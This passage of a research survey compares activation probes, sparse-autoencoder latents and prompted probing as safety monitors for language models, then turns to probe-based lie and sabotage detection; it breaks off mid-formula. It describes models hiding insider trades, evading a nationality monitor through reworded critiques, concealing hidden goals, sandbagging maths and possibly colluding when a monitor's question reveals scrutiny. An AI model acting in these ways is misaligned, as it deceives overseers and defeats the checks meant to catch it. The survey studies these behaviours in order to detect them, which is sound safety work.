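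With so many dictionaries and settings available, some latent probe will beat the baselines on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they call a "quiver of arrows". They picked the best raw-activation method for each task on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added latent probes to the candidates and repeated both steps. The difference between the two test scores is what a builder would gain from having latents available, and it can be negative. For example, if a latent probe scores 0.91 on validation data and logistic regression scores 0.90, the procedure picks the latent probe. If the latent probe then scores 0.88 on test data and logistic regression scores 0.90, adding the latent probe lowers the test score by 0.02.

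With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose latents on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried four conditions in which they expected a small set of meaningful inputs to help:

- training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples
- positive examples making up 5% to 95% of the data
- wrong labels on up to half the training examples
- shifted versions of eight datasets, for instance in another language

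In the first two conditions, latents did not improve average performance at any setting, although the procedure chose them on as many as 40 tasks. In the other two conditions, the validation data is misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single probe on latents directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The latent probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on shifted data.

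An average over 113 tasks protects well against cherry-picking, but it is weak evidence about any one safety task. Some of the tasks are unrelated to safety, such as guessing whether a headline ran on the front page. Latents could still be useful for detecting a particular kind of harm, although a builder would need good validation data to find out.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024 to see whether they had improved over time. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that this kind of test, though the most reliable of those it audited, is poor at distinguishing variants of the same architecture. The comparison could therefore have missed a small improvement.

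### How much of the advantage is pooling

The Anthropic study took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues at first read only the last token. When they switched to maxima on a sample of their tasks, the share on which latents beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

But the baselines could still read only one token. From earlier tokens, it contains only what the model's attention moved there, and nothing ensures that this includes everything the classifier might need. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the raw activations an attention probe, a simpler version of those later tested on Gemini. When the baselines included this probe and both sides could use either pooled or last-token versions, the latents' win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their earlier wins had come from reading more tokens.

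The paper mentions 60 datasets, but 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7% can't all be shares of 60. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The direction of the change makes sense, but these percentages are based on too few tasks for its exact size to mean much.

The Anthropic study's baseline had a related weakness. For a pooled comparison, it took the maximum of each residual coordinate separately, which works badly. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in a post about their paper that they kept running into the same problem, with promising results for latents disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

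OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, April 2025) shows what the dictionary itself may contribute to pooling. Tillman and Mossing studied a version of GPT-4o with a dictionary of 512,000 latents. Their four tasks were detecting harassment and detecting violence in passages labelled by experts, detecting wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Their main latent probe took each latent's maximum over the text and kept the 1,000 latents that differed most between classes.

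With enough training data, this probe beat a raw probe on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers. It did worse on sentiment when training data was scarce, probably because the model already summarises a review's sentiment at the last token, so the other tokens mostly add noise. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate made the raw probe worse, as it did in the 113-task study.

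Tillman and Mossing then removed the nonlinearity from the dictionary and took the maximum of each latent's input value z_i instead. The results were about the same, so the sparsity of the latents contributed little. The benefit came from taking a maximum along each of many directions. A control with random directions would show whether the directions need to be learned by a dictionary. OpenAI's raw probes also didn't include a learned attention probe, the baseline that had removed most of the latents' wins elsewhere.

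Pooling affects both what a probe learns and how well it scores. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that, in the same layer, the direction found at the last token was almost at right angles to the one found after max-pooling. No single pooling rule is best. *SALLIE* (2026), a study of jailbreak and prompt-injection detection, got better F1 scores from the last token than from the mean over tokens in three of four settings. A comparison that pools latents and raw activations differently is therefore partly a comparison of pooling rules.

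### Prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing also tested a third method, prompted probing, which needs no dictionary. The monitor gives the model the text to be checked, followed by a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passage contains violence. A linear probe then reads the residual stream at the last token, just before the model would answer.

An ordinary last-token probe relies on whatever information the model gathered to continue the text. The question makes the model more likely to gather all the information relevant to violence in one place. This makes the probe's task easier, though it still needs labelled examples.

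It was the most data-efficient method in the study and clearly beat the plain last-token probe, especially with few examples. With plenty of data, it performed about as well as the max-pooled latents. Combining the two brought no substantial improvement, which suggests that they capture much the same information.

An alternative to a probe is to ask the model directly. Tillman and Mossing scored each text by how much more strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No". This baseline needed no training data and was strong, but all three kinds of probe beat it when given enough training examples. The gap was especially large for wrong answers to factual questions. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the question and did not let the model reason before answering, so they think their results understate what a prompted model can do.

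Prompted probing loses the main advantage of an activation monitor, because the model has to read the text again in a new format. Putting the question at the end reduces the extra computation when there are several categories to check. With a 1,000-token passage and ten 40-token questions, the model must process about 10,400 tokens if each question comes first, but only about 1,400 if the questions come last, because it can read the passage once and then each question separately. Putting the question only at the end worked almost as well as putting it in both places.

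The question also reveals to the model that someone is checking the text. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model could learn to treat the question as a signal to collude with the system under review. A probe that reads the original activations gives no such signal.

For ordinary moderation, a small fine-tuned model may be a better choice than either method. Tillman and Mossing mention, without a formal test, that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation on more data matched or slightly outperformed their best probes.

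### New languages, formats and sources

The studies' results differ most when the test data is of a different kind from the training data. Tillman and Mossing ran four such tests, covering both harassment and violence. Two went from English to other languages, and two switched between single messages and conversations. Latents hurt performance on the new data in two of the four tests. This happened mainly when the language changed, and the methods performed more similarly when the format changed. Prompted probing matched or beat the plain probe in all four.

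Tillman and Mossing compared probes that did equally well on familiar data, so "hurt" here means that the latent probe did worse than its raw match on unfamiliar data. Suppose a latent probe scores 0.95 on English, the familiar data, and 0.88 on other languages, while a raw probe trained on the same examples scores 0.92 and 0.87. If a raw probe with more training data reaches 0.95 and 0.90, the latents count as worse, even though they beat the raw probe trained on the same number of labels on both kinds of text. A builder with a fixed set of labels might still prefer the latents. The test sets were also small, with 522 passages for each category before the split by language.

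This looks like the reverse of Anthropic's result on translated prompts. The weak pooling of Anthropic's raw baseline may explain some of the difference. Another likely factor is whether a dictionary has a latent for the concept in general or only for its English form. Kantamneni and colleagues found an English-only latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A residual probe could use other signals that the two languages share.

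They also checked whether the probes failed because they relied on irrelevant latents. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank each probe's eight latents by relevance, based on descriptions of the latents. Dropping the less relevant ones raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of three tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. Irrelevant latents therefore explained only a small part of the drop, and most of it came from relevant latents that stopped working on the shifted data.

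Even when a dictionary contains a latent that works everywhere, it can be hard to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, February 2025) tested ways to detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. The researchers used 2,000 questions about short passages to choose single latents from Gemma 2, and compared them with a linear probe on the residual stream. On similar questions, the probe was about 90% accurate and the best latents about 80%.

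Both the probe and the latents were erratic on other kinds of question. Some of the best latents matched the probe on a second set of passage questions, and a few did well at recognising celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents failed on yes/no questions. The dictionary contained good latents for the yes/no, equation and celebrity questions, but they weren't the ones selected using the original training questions, so a builder without examples of the new data can't tell which latent to trust. Combining several latents improved accuracy on familiar questions, but on new ones it did no better than the best single latent.

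### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest result for latents on shifted data comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire sells interpretability services and wrote the report with its customer, so it had a commercial interest in a positive result. Still, it also reports where its method did worse.

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from English and Japanese messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons it couldn't train the monitor on real messages, so Goodfire trained probes on messages written by a language model and tested them on real ones. The probes read a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran beside the main model, and labeled each token with a type of personal data or none. The main measure was recall, the share of personal data that the monitor found.

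The latent probe had the best recall of all the probes, and its performance dropped much less than the raw probe's when it moved from synthetic to real messages. Attention probes did better than the plain raw probe but generalised less well than the latent probe, even after Goodfire had tried many settings. But DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, equalled the latent probe when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of the personal data, and beat it when finding half of the item was enough. In favour of probes, Goodfire argues that a company can cheaply add new ones to the same activations without retraining a whole model.

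Decision trees may have put the raw probe at a disadvantage. Goodfire used them for both main probes, with a random forest on latents and boosted trees on raw activations. A tree splits on one input at a time, which suits latents but not residual coordinates. A linear probe can detect that one coordinate is larger than another with a single weighted sum, while a tree has to approximate that diagonal boundary with many small steps. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had already found that latents beat raw activations when both use decision trees. But Goodfire also tried logistic regression on raw activations and found that boosted trees did better, so the choice of trees can't be the whole explanation.

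### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Raw-activation rivals | Latents on familiar data | Latents on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken, Marcus and colleagues | Biological weapons | Last token, or maximum of each coordinate | Equal or slightly better | Better on translated and encoded prompts, slightly worse on human-written ones |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Answerable questions | Linear probe | Worse | Mixed |
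| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | Five kinds of classifier, plus attention | No average gain | Often worse |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | Linear probe | Nearly equal with several latents | Worse |
| Tillman and Mossing | Moderation, wrong answers, sentiment | Linear probe, mainly on the last token | Better on three of four tasks | Worse in two of four tests |
| Goodfire | Personal data | Boosted trees, attention | Better, except in English alone | Better |

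Pooling and weak baselines explain much of the conflict between studies. Latents tended to help less in studies that gave probes on raw activations more ways to use the whole text. Goodfire's result is the exception. Its comparison included attention probes, and it didn't need to pool latents over a text because every token had its own label.

The type of concept may matter more in that case. A phone number or an address appears at a specific place in the text, and a dictionary trained on ordinary web pages will have had many examples to learn from. Harmful intent has to be judged from the whole request, and that judgement may depend on many latents at once. Smith and colleagues interpret the 113-task results similarly, saying that latents did better on simple tasks where one latent was highly relevant. Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that latents were good at detecting specific word pairs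 also fits this explanation.

Label noise is another possible explanation, but the evidence conflicts. Goodfire deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data in its training set, and latents generally did better than raw activations, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for latents under label noise. The noise differed, though, because Goodfire labelled one type of personal data as another, while Kantamneni and colleagues flipped yes/no labels. The two studies also used different classifiers.

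A grammar dataset in the 113-task study shows how easily label noise can mislead. By majority vote, three language models classified a quarter of its labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. But over all the sentences, with corrected labels, the three methods were about equally accurate, so the single latent must have been less accurate than the other two methods on the remaining sentences.

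Goodfire also suggests that its smaller dictionary helped. It had 32,768 latents, eight for each residual dimension, whereas most earlier studies used about 32 per dimension. Goodfire reasons that larger dictionaries have more feature splitting, which hurts probes trained on few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference, but they tested this on familiar data and used only one dictionary for the shifted datasets, so Goodfire's explanation remains open.

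Finally, "shifted data" covers very different problems. Goodfire's monitor had to ignore quirks of synthetic messages, which is where a sparse set of inputs might help most. It didn't have to handle a new language, because the dictionary and probes had both been trained on Japanese before the test. Translation and new jailbreaks can instead remove the signal that a latent responds to. A builder should test the kind of shift that the monitor will face, because success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another.

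### What the tests show about dictionaries

Soon after the Google DeepMind results appeared, interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Anthropic's Sam Marks argued publicly about what the results meant. Marks thought the tests provided less evidence about sparse autoencoders than Nanda believed. Nanda is an author of both the DeepMind study and the 113-task study, so these two negative results are not fully independent.

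Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary, with nothing missing and every latent meaningful, might not give sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is.

A simple example supports him. Suppose a perfect dictionary has a separate latent for each of 50 equally common kinds of harm. Even with this dictionary, a probe limited to 20 latents can catch at most 40% of harmful requests, while a residual probe can respond to all 50 kinds through a single direction.

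Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several kinds of evidence, including other failed applications and known defects such as absorption and missing features. He also defended the test, arguing that people need to detect harmful intent, and that if a linear probe can do it and a dictionary can't, that counts against the dictionary. He would have accepted latents that came close to the probe's performance. A large gap suggested to him that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs weren't good enough.

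A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post raised a third possibility, that the dictionary correctly found the model's own version of harmful intent, which differs slightly from the definition behind the labels. Such a latent would be a worse detector but might better predict what the model will do.

Nanda's argument is enough for someone choosing what a monitor should read, since it doesn't matter to them whether a latent probe fails because of the dictionary or the restriction to a few latents. For judging the dictionaries themselves, Marks's objection is a good one against the sparse probes. But it doesn't apply to the test on reconstructions, because that probe could use every latent and a perfect dictionary would have lost nothing. The drop of 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar texts is therefore evidence about these particular dictionaries. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction should lower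 people's opinion of SAEs specifically.

They also disagreed about what it means when a simple baseline wins. Marks counts a linear probe as an ordinary classifier unless someone studies the direction it finds. By that standard, a probe's success makes interpretability as a whole look less necessary, not just SAEs look worse than another interpretability method.

Marks proposed what he considers a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. In a small version of this test in the 113-task study, the language model o1 chose the latents, and this helped only modestly. The experiment covered only three tasks, with eight latents each, which is too few to settle the question.

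### Whether a high score means more than harmful-looking text

All these comparisons assume that the labels capture what the operator cares about. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) examines this assumption. Despite its title, it tests probes on the model's ordinary hidden states, without a dictionary. Its main point is that recognising a harmful request is different from predicting an unsafe answer, because a model can recognise the request and refuse it.

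AUROC can hide the difference between detecting harmful requests and predicting unsafe answers. Suppose half of all requests are harmful and the model complies with half of those. A probe that detects harmful requests perfectly but provides no other information has an AUROC of 0.83 as a predictor of unsafe answers. Among the harmful requests alone, its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

Li and colleagues tested four families of open models in five scenarios. In one, which changed the persona in the conversation, the probes' AUROC was on average 0.20 higher than the comparison method's. But response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 to 0.71 on the other models. Only one probe, for Mistral 7B, did better than length, by 2.5 points. Most of the probes' apparent success could therefore have come from telling long answers from short ones.

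The choice of baseline mattered just as much, because a simple search for refusal phrases made the probes look far better than they were. The probes beat that search by about 0.4 in a scenario that presented requests as part of an evaluation. Against the best of several dedicated safety classifiers, they were 0.018 ahead at recognising harmful requests and 0.010 behind at predicting unsafe answers.

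Item numbers in the prompts also correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both training and test sets. Li and colleagues fixed these problems in a second study and trained new probes directly on whether the answer was unsafe, as judged by other language models. The probe for Llama read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and had an AUROC of 0.983. Among harmful requests alone it reached 0.973, so it had learned more than whether a request was harmful. The probes for the other three models had overall AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.938. In one example, a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence scored 0.998 for harmfulness but only 0.069 for an unsafe answer, and the model refused.

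A probe can therefore predict behaviour if its labels describe behaviour. Most moderation probes in this area learn only from labels that describe the text, and their main risk is confusing harmful content with alarming vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that residual probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

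Scores also vary greatly between datasets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small neural networks reading Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 99.1% on WildJailbreak but only about 83% on BeaverTails and AEGIS, two other safety datasets. A near-perfect score may mostly reflect how easy a dataset's classes are to tell apart.

Google DeepMind's score of 0.999 needs the same scrutiny. Its shifted test set was better than most because it included harmless prompts that look harmful, but only the harmful requests had jailbreaks attached. A probe could have gained a lot by recognising the elaborate role-play that many jailbreaks share, and Smith and colleagues give no score for a classifier that sees only length or vocabulary. The comparison between latents and raw activations still holds, since both were given the same texts. But the advantage of raw activations may have come partly from recognising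 jailbreaks rather than harmful intent.

### The missing test of neurons

No published study appears to test neurons, the residual stream and a learned dictionary on the same safety task. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues suggested that neurons were probably the best option after latents for finding misleading cues in a dataset, but they didn't test neurons. None of the other five comparisons includes neurons either.

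Combining separate studies doesn't establish that the residual stream works best, followed by neurons and then dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a few neurons classified text slightly better than a few transcoder latents, and Smith and colleagues found that a residual probe beat latents. But the dictionaries in the first study read an MLP, those in the second read the residual stream, and the tasks differed as well. The neurons' lead was also small enough that a change of pooling rule or baseline could easily reverse it.

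## Detecting deception

A reader can usually tell from the wording of a request whether it is harmful. Whether an answer is a lie also depends on what the model treats as true, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and not from another. This makes deception much harder to label than harmful requests, and a probe can only learn to detect what its training labels mark.

### What counts as a lie

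Suppose an AI agent reports that a security breach affected no documents, and the report is false. The agent may be mistaken. Or it may have read a log listing the stolen documents and contradicted it, which makes the report a knowing falsehood. If it did so to stop its overseer from intervening, that is strategic deception. It may also be playing a character in a story or translating someone else's lie. The agent writes the same sentence in each case, but a deception monitor should raise an alarm only for the knowing falsehood and the strategic deception.

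Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give examples where even a careful reader can't tell whether a model is lying. In one, from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but described itself snapping to attention, which suggests that it took the prompt for a writing exercise. In another test, a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. The researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. The Qwen prompt may therefore have changed what Gemini treated as true, in which case it wasn't lying about its identity.

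A model's motives are even harder to identify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which evaded the monitor. This change could reflect a plan to conceal information or just a habit that training rewarded.

Many researchers therefore try to detect knowing falsehoods rather than deception, because this requires no judgement about motives. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly states it, the model gives it as the answer when nothing pushes it to lie, or the model's training required it to learn the fact. Only the first kind lets someone label a lie from the transcript alone. However, some knowing falsehoods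 deceive nobody, such as the answers a model gives when a user proposes a game of "wrong answers only".

### How a probe can learn the instruction

Much of the current work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained linear probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them in scenarios where the model deceives without being told to, for example by hiding an insider trade from its manager. The probes transferred to these scenarios, which was encouraging because nobody can collect many real examples of strategic deception.

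One of their training sets pairs each true fact with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest. The probe reads each fact without its last five tokens, so the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely. The examples labeled "dishonest" are the ones with the instruction to be dishonest, and their text is otherwise identical to that of the honest examples.

Let I be 1 if the prompt asks for lies and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if the answer is a lie and 0 otherwise. If the training set contains only examples where (I, F) is (1, 1) or (0, 0), a probe that measures I, a probe that measures F and a probe that measures their average will all separate the two classes perfectly. The probes disagree only when I and F differ, as in (1, 0), where the model answers truthfully despite the instruction. The first probe flags that answer and the second doesn't, but the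 training examples give no reason to prefer either one.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built the missing cases. They had three models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the easy test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. In the hard test, the true answer and the persona's false one both follow the persona's prompt, so the prompt no longer reveals which is which. A separate test pits truth against obedience. It asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including replicas of two Apollo probes:

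| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, true and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

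A probe that read only the prompt would score 0.5 in the hard test. Apollo's instruction probe scored lower, so it probably also responded to something negatively correlated with truth in that test. Obedience is a good candidate, because a true answer breaks character. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 when truth conflicted with the formatting instruction, and the exception ranked lies and true answers in the wrong order in other tests.

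Obedience can't be the whole explanation, though. The DolusChat probe did worst of all when truth conflicted with obedience, but it lost almost nothing in the hard persona test.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added questions where the system prompt orders a wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were correct. This supplies the (1, 0) cases. They designed the training data to pass the obedience test, so the perfect score there isn't surprising, but the persona results are good evidence that better labels help. They count as a lie anything that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs, so an operator who allows role-play can expect alarms about fictional characters.

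*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which probes of the instruction type still separated honest from deceptive instructions when the inserted response stated no value, so there was nothing to lie about.

The confusion also causes false alarms. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two Apollo probes on harmless text. Both flagged between 87% and 100% of sarcastic remarks, "wrong answers only" games and an actor's rehearsed lines. They flagged less than 36% of translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, so mentioning a lie is not enough to trigger them. The role-play probe flagged 96% of answers given in a medieval peasant persona, while the instruction probe flagged 4%. Flagging the "wrong answers only" games is an error because Apollo's stated target was strategic deception, though it would be correct for a detector of knowing falsehoods.

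### Lies that nobody asked for

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama 3.1 70B is instructed to tell with lies it tells when a scenario merely gives it a reason to. Luikham computed a direction for each kind by subtracting the mean activation on honest responses from the mean on deceptive ones. At layer 35, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, whereas two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. The two kinds of lie clearly share something, but their directions are about 60 degrees apart, so a probe trained on one kind could learn features that the other lacks.

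A probe that Luikham trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe with spontaneous lies in its training data. Instructed examples were much less useful for identifying the type of lie. A classifier trained on them recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

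A monitor in this setting also has to read the response, because a probe at the last token of the prompt could barely predict a spontaneous lie (0.604). These results all come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote.

The labelling problem also recurs with spontaneous lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) prints several unprompted lies that its DolusChat probe missed. In one, a logistics AI has to tell a religious leader how safe his community's donation shipments have been, after an audit found that explosives had passed through undetected. The response labelled truthful and the one labelled deceptive both disclose this finding, so it's hard to call it a mistake that the probe gave each a 9% probability of being a lie.

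The same study shows how many false alarms a change of dataset can cause. A probe trained on MASK, with its threshold set to catch 99% of the lies in DolusChat, also flagged about half of Llama 3.1 8B's truthful answers.

### Twenty to a hundred directions

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a linear probe could distinguish a model's arguments for wrong answers from its arguments for right ones. Six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote both kinds of argument for exam questions, and the probe was trained on activations at the last token of each argument. Its accuracy was near chance in the smallest models, reached about 80% in ordinary models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and exceeded 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

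They then removed the probe's direction w from every activation vector x,

x_new = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes could only guess. It took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

This is evidence that the signal is redundant, but the count is not the number of separate "deception features". Suppose the two classes differ by (1, 1) on average, and the noise has variance 1 on the first coordinate and 4 on the second. The best linear probe gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, with w = (1, 0.25), and has an AUROC of 0.79 if the noise is Gaussian. Removing that direction leaves a difference of about (−0.18, 0.71) between the class means, so a second probe still has an AUROC of 0.60. The procedure finds two directions even though the class means differ along a single line.

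If many directions carry overlapping information, a monitor may not need to read 100 of them. A probe that finds one good direction may be enough, and a few well-chosen neurons might be enough too. Boxo and colleagues didn't test that. Their labels mark whether the model had to argue for a wrong answer, which they acknowledge may not capture true deception. Some of the later directions could reflect poor arguments or unusual wording instead.

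### Lie types, depth and a dictionary

There is little direct evidence on how well learned dictionaries help detect deception, and most of it comes from one workshop-length study. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes on the residual stream of Gemma 2 27B with probes on the 131,072 latents of a public SAE for the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They trained the probes on 1,000 DolusChat examples, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies by open models.

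The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression. In the last two columns, the probe was trained on half of the test dataset and read the answer to a follow-up question about deception, so these scores estimate how much information was available under good conditions.

| Lie | Residual | SAE | Residual, same dataset | SAE, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model's own identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
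| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The first two columns are little help in comparing the representations, because both probes mostly failed. In the last two, with suitable labels, latents did about as well as the residual stream, so the dictionary had apparently kept most of the usable signal. In the harmful-intent test, a dictionary's reconstruction lost accuracy on unfamiliar texts, but the "same dataset" probes here were tested on the kind of text they were trained on. Moustafa and colleagues also gave the classifier all the latents. The main reason to want a dictionary is that a handful of readable latents might be enough to detect a lie, and their result doesn't show whether they are.

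There is even less evidence for detecting deception by reading individual neurons. None of the deception studies here does this, and the closest evidence is still the work on hallucination.

Moustafa and colleagues tested probes at different depths in another model, Mistral Small 3.1. Moving the logistic probe from a fifth to two-thirds of the way through the layers raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about identity, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. No single type of lie was the best training data in every case, and the full mixture was never the best choice. Quadratic probes, which can use products of activations, gave no consistent gain over linear ones.

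The strangest result is an AUROC of about 0.13 when Mistral denied having hazardous knowledge. The probe scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies in about 87% of pairs, so its scores did separate the two, but in the wrong direction. Obedience may explain this too, because safety training encourages a model to withhold hazardous knowledge. A probe that had learned to associate compliance with honesty might therefore score a false denial as honest.

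### Larger probes and a larger dataset

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues approached the same failures differently and with far more data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a user question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and the truth after an honest one. The word is the same in both cases, so the probe has to use what came before it to tell them apart.

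They compared four kinds of probe, each with access to six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

- a linear probe on one token, trained for each layer and averaged over layers
- a small neural network used in the same way
- EFC, which joins the layers at each token, compresses them, and uses both the average over tokens and the way the compressed values vary together
- an "axial" probe, a small transformer that passes information across tokens and then across layers

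In the main test, which covered sabotage, an agent worked on an ordinary task and, in some runs, also had instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each action the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the difference between the probe's readings for "Yes" and "No" as the score. The honest examples included steps taken under the same secret instructions before the sabotage began, so the probe could not do well just by detecting the instructions.

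The best AUROCs were 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The strongest text monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider when few false alarms were allowed. At a 1% false positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, EFC caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large language model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues set the thresholds for this comparison on the test data, so a deployed monitor would probably do somewhat worse.

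On most of the larger models, the four probes were within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. Kimi K3 was the exception when it was the agent under test:

| Probe | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Linear, one token | 0.89 |
| Neural network, one token | 0.94 |
| EFC | 0.98 |
| Axial | 0.98 |

The gain from 0.89 to 0.94 comes from nonlinearity, since both probes read the same activations. The further gain to 0.98 may come from reading more tokens. A linear probe that combined scores over many tokens, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak defence, would help to separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of reading more tokens, but the comparison doesn't include one. Results kept improving as training data was added, up to the full dataset, so someone with a simple probe might gain more from new examples than from a new design.

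Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested these probes on a harder problem, detecting lies that the transcript can't reveal. They used eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. They removed the reasoning and compared false denials of the real goal with honest denials of goals the model didn't have. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others. But the probe wasn't clearly better than a simple baseline, which measured how strongly the model's answer probabilities favoured admitting a lie when asked. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the baseline.

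For the remaining model, which was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the AUROC was only 0.63. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal in the test conversation. When they added an example of its bad behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how hard it is to tell whether a miss is the probe's fault when the label depends on what the model believes.

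Another of the eight promotes a fictional cloud provider only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, at a false positive rate of 2%, when the prompt marked the user as a business customer. It caught only 2% when the prompt marked the user as a free customer, so an auditor who asked only in that setting would have missed the goal almost completely.

### Learning from a handful of real cases

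Large synthetic datasets substitute for real examples of deception, of which operators usually have few. A company may have millions of honest transcripts and five in which its model deceived someone. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with spam and honesty tasks. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of positives and negatives.

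A simple probe shows why. Suppose it uses the difference between the two class means, and each activation has noise with variance σ². With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the variance of that difference is

σ² (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

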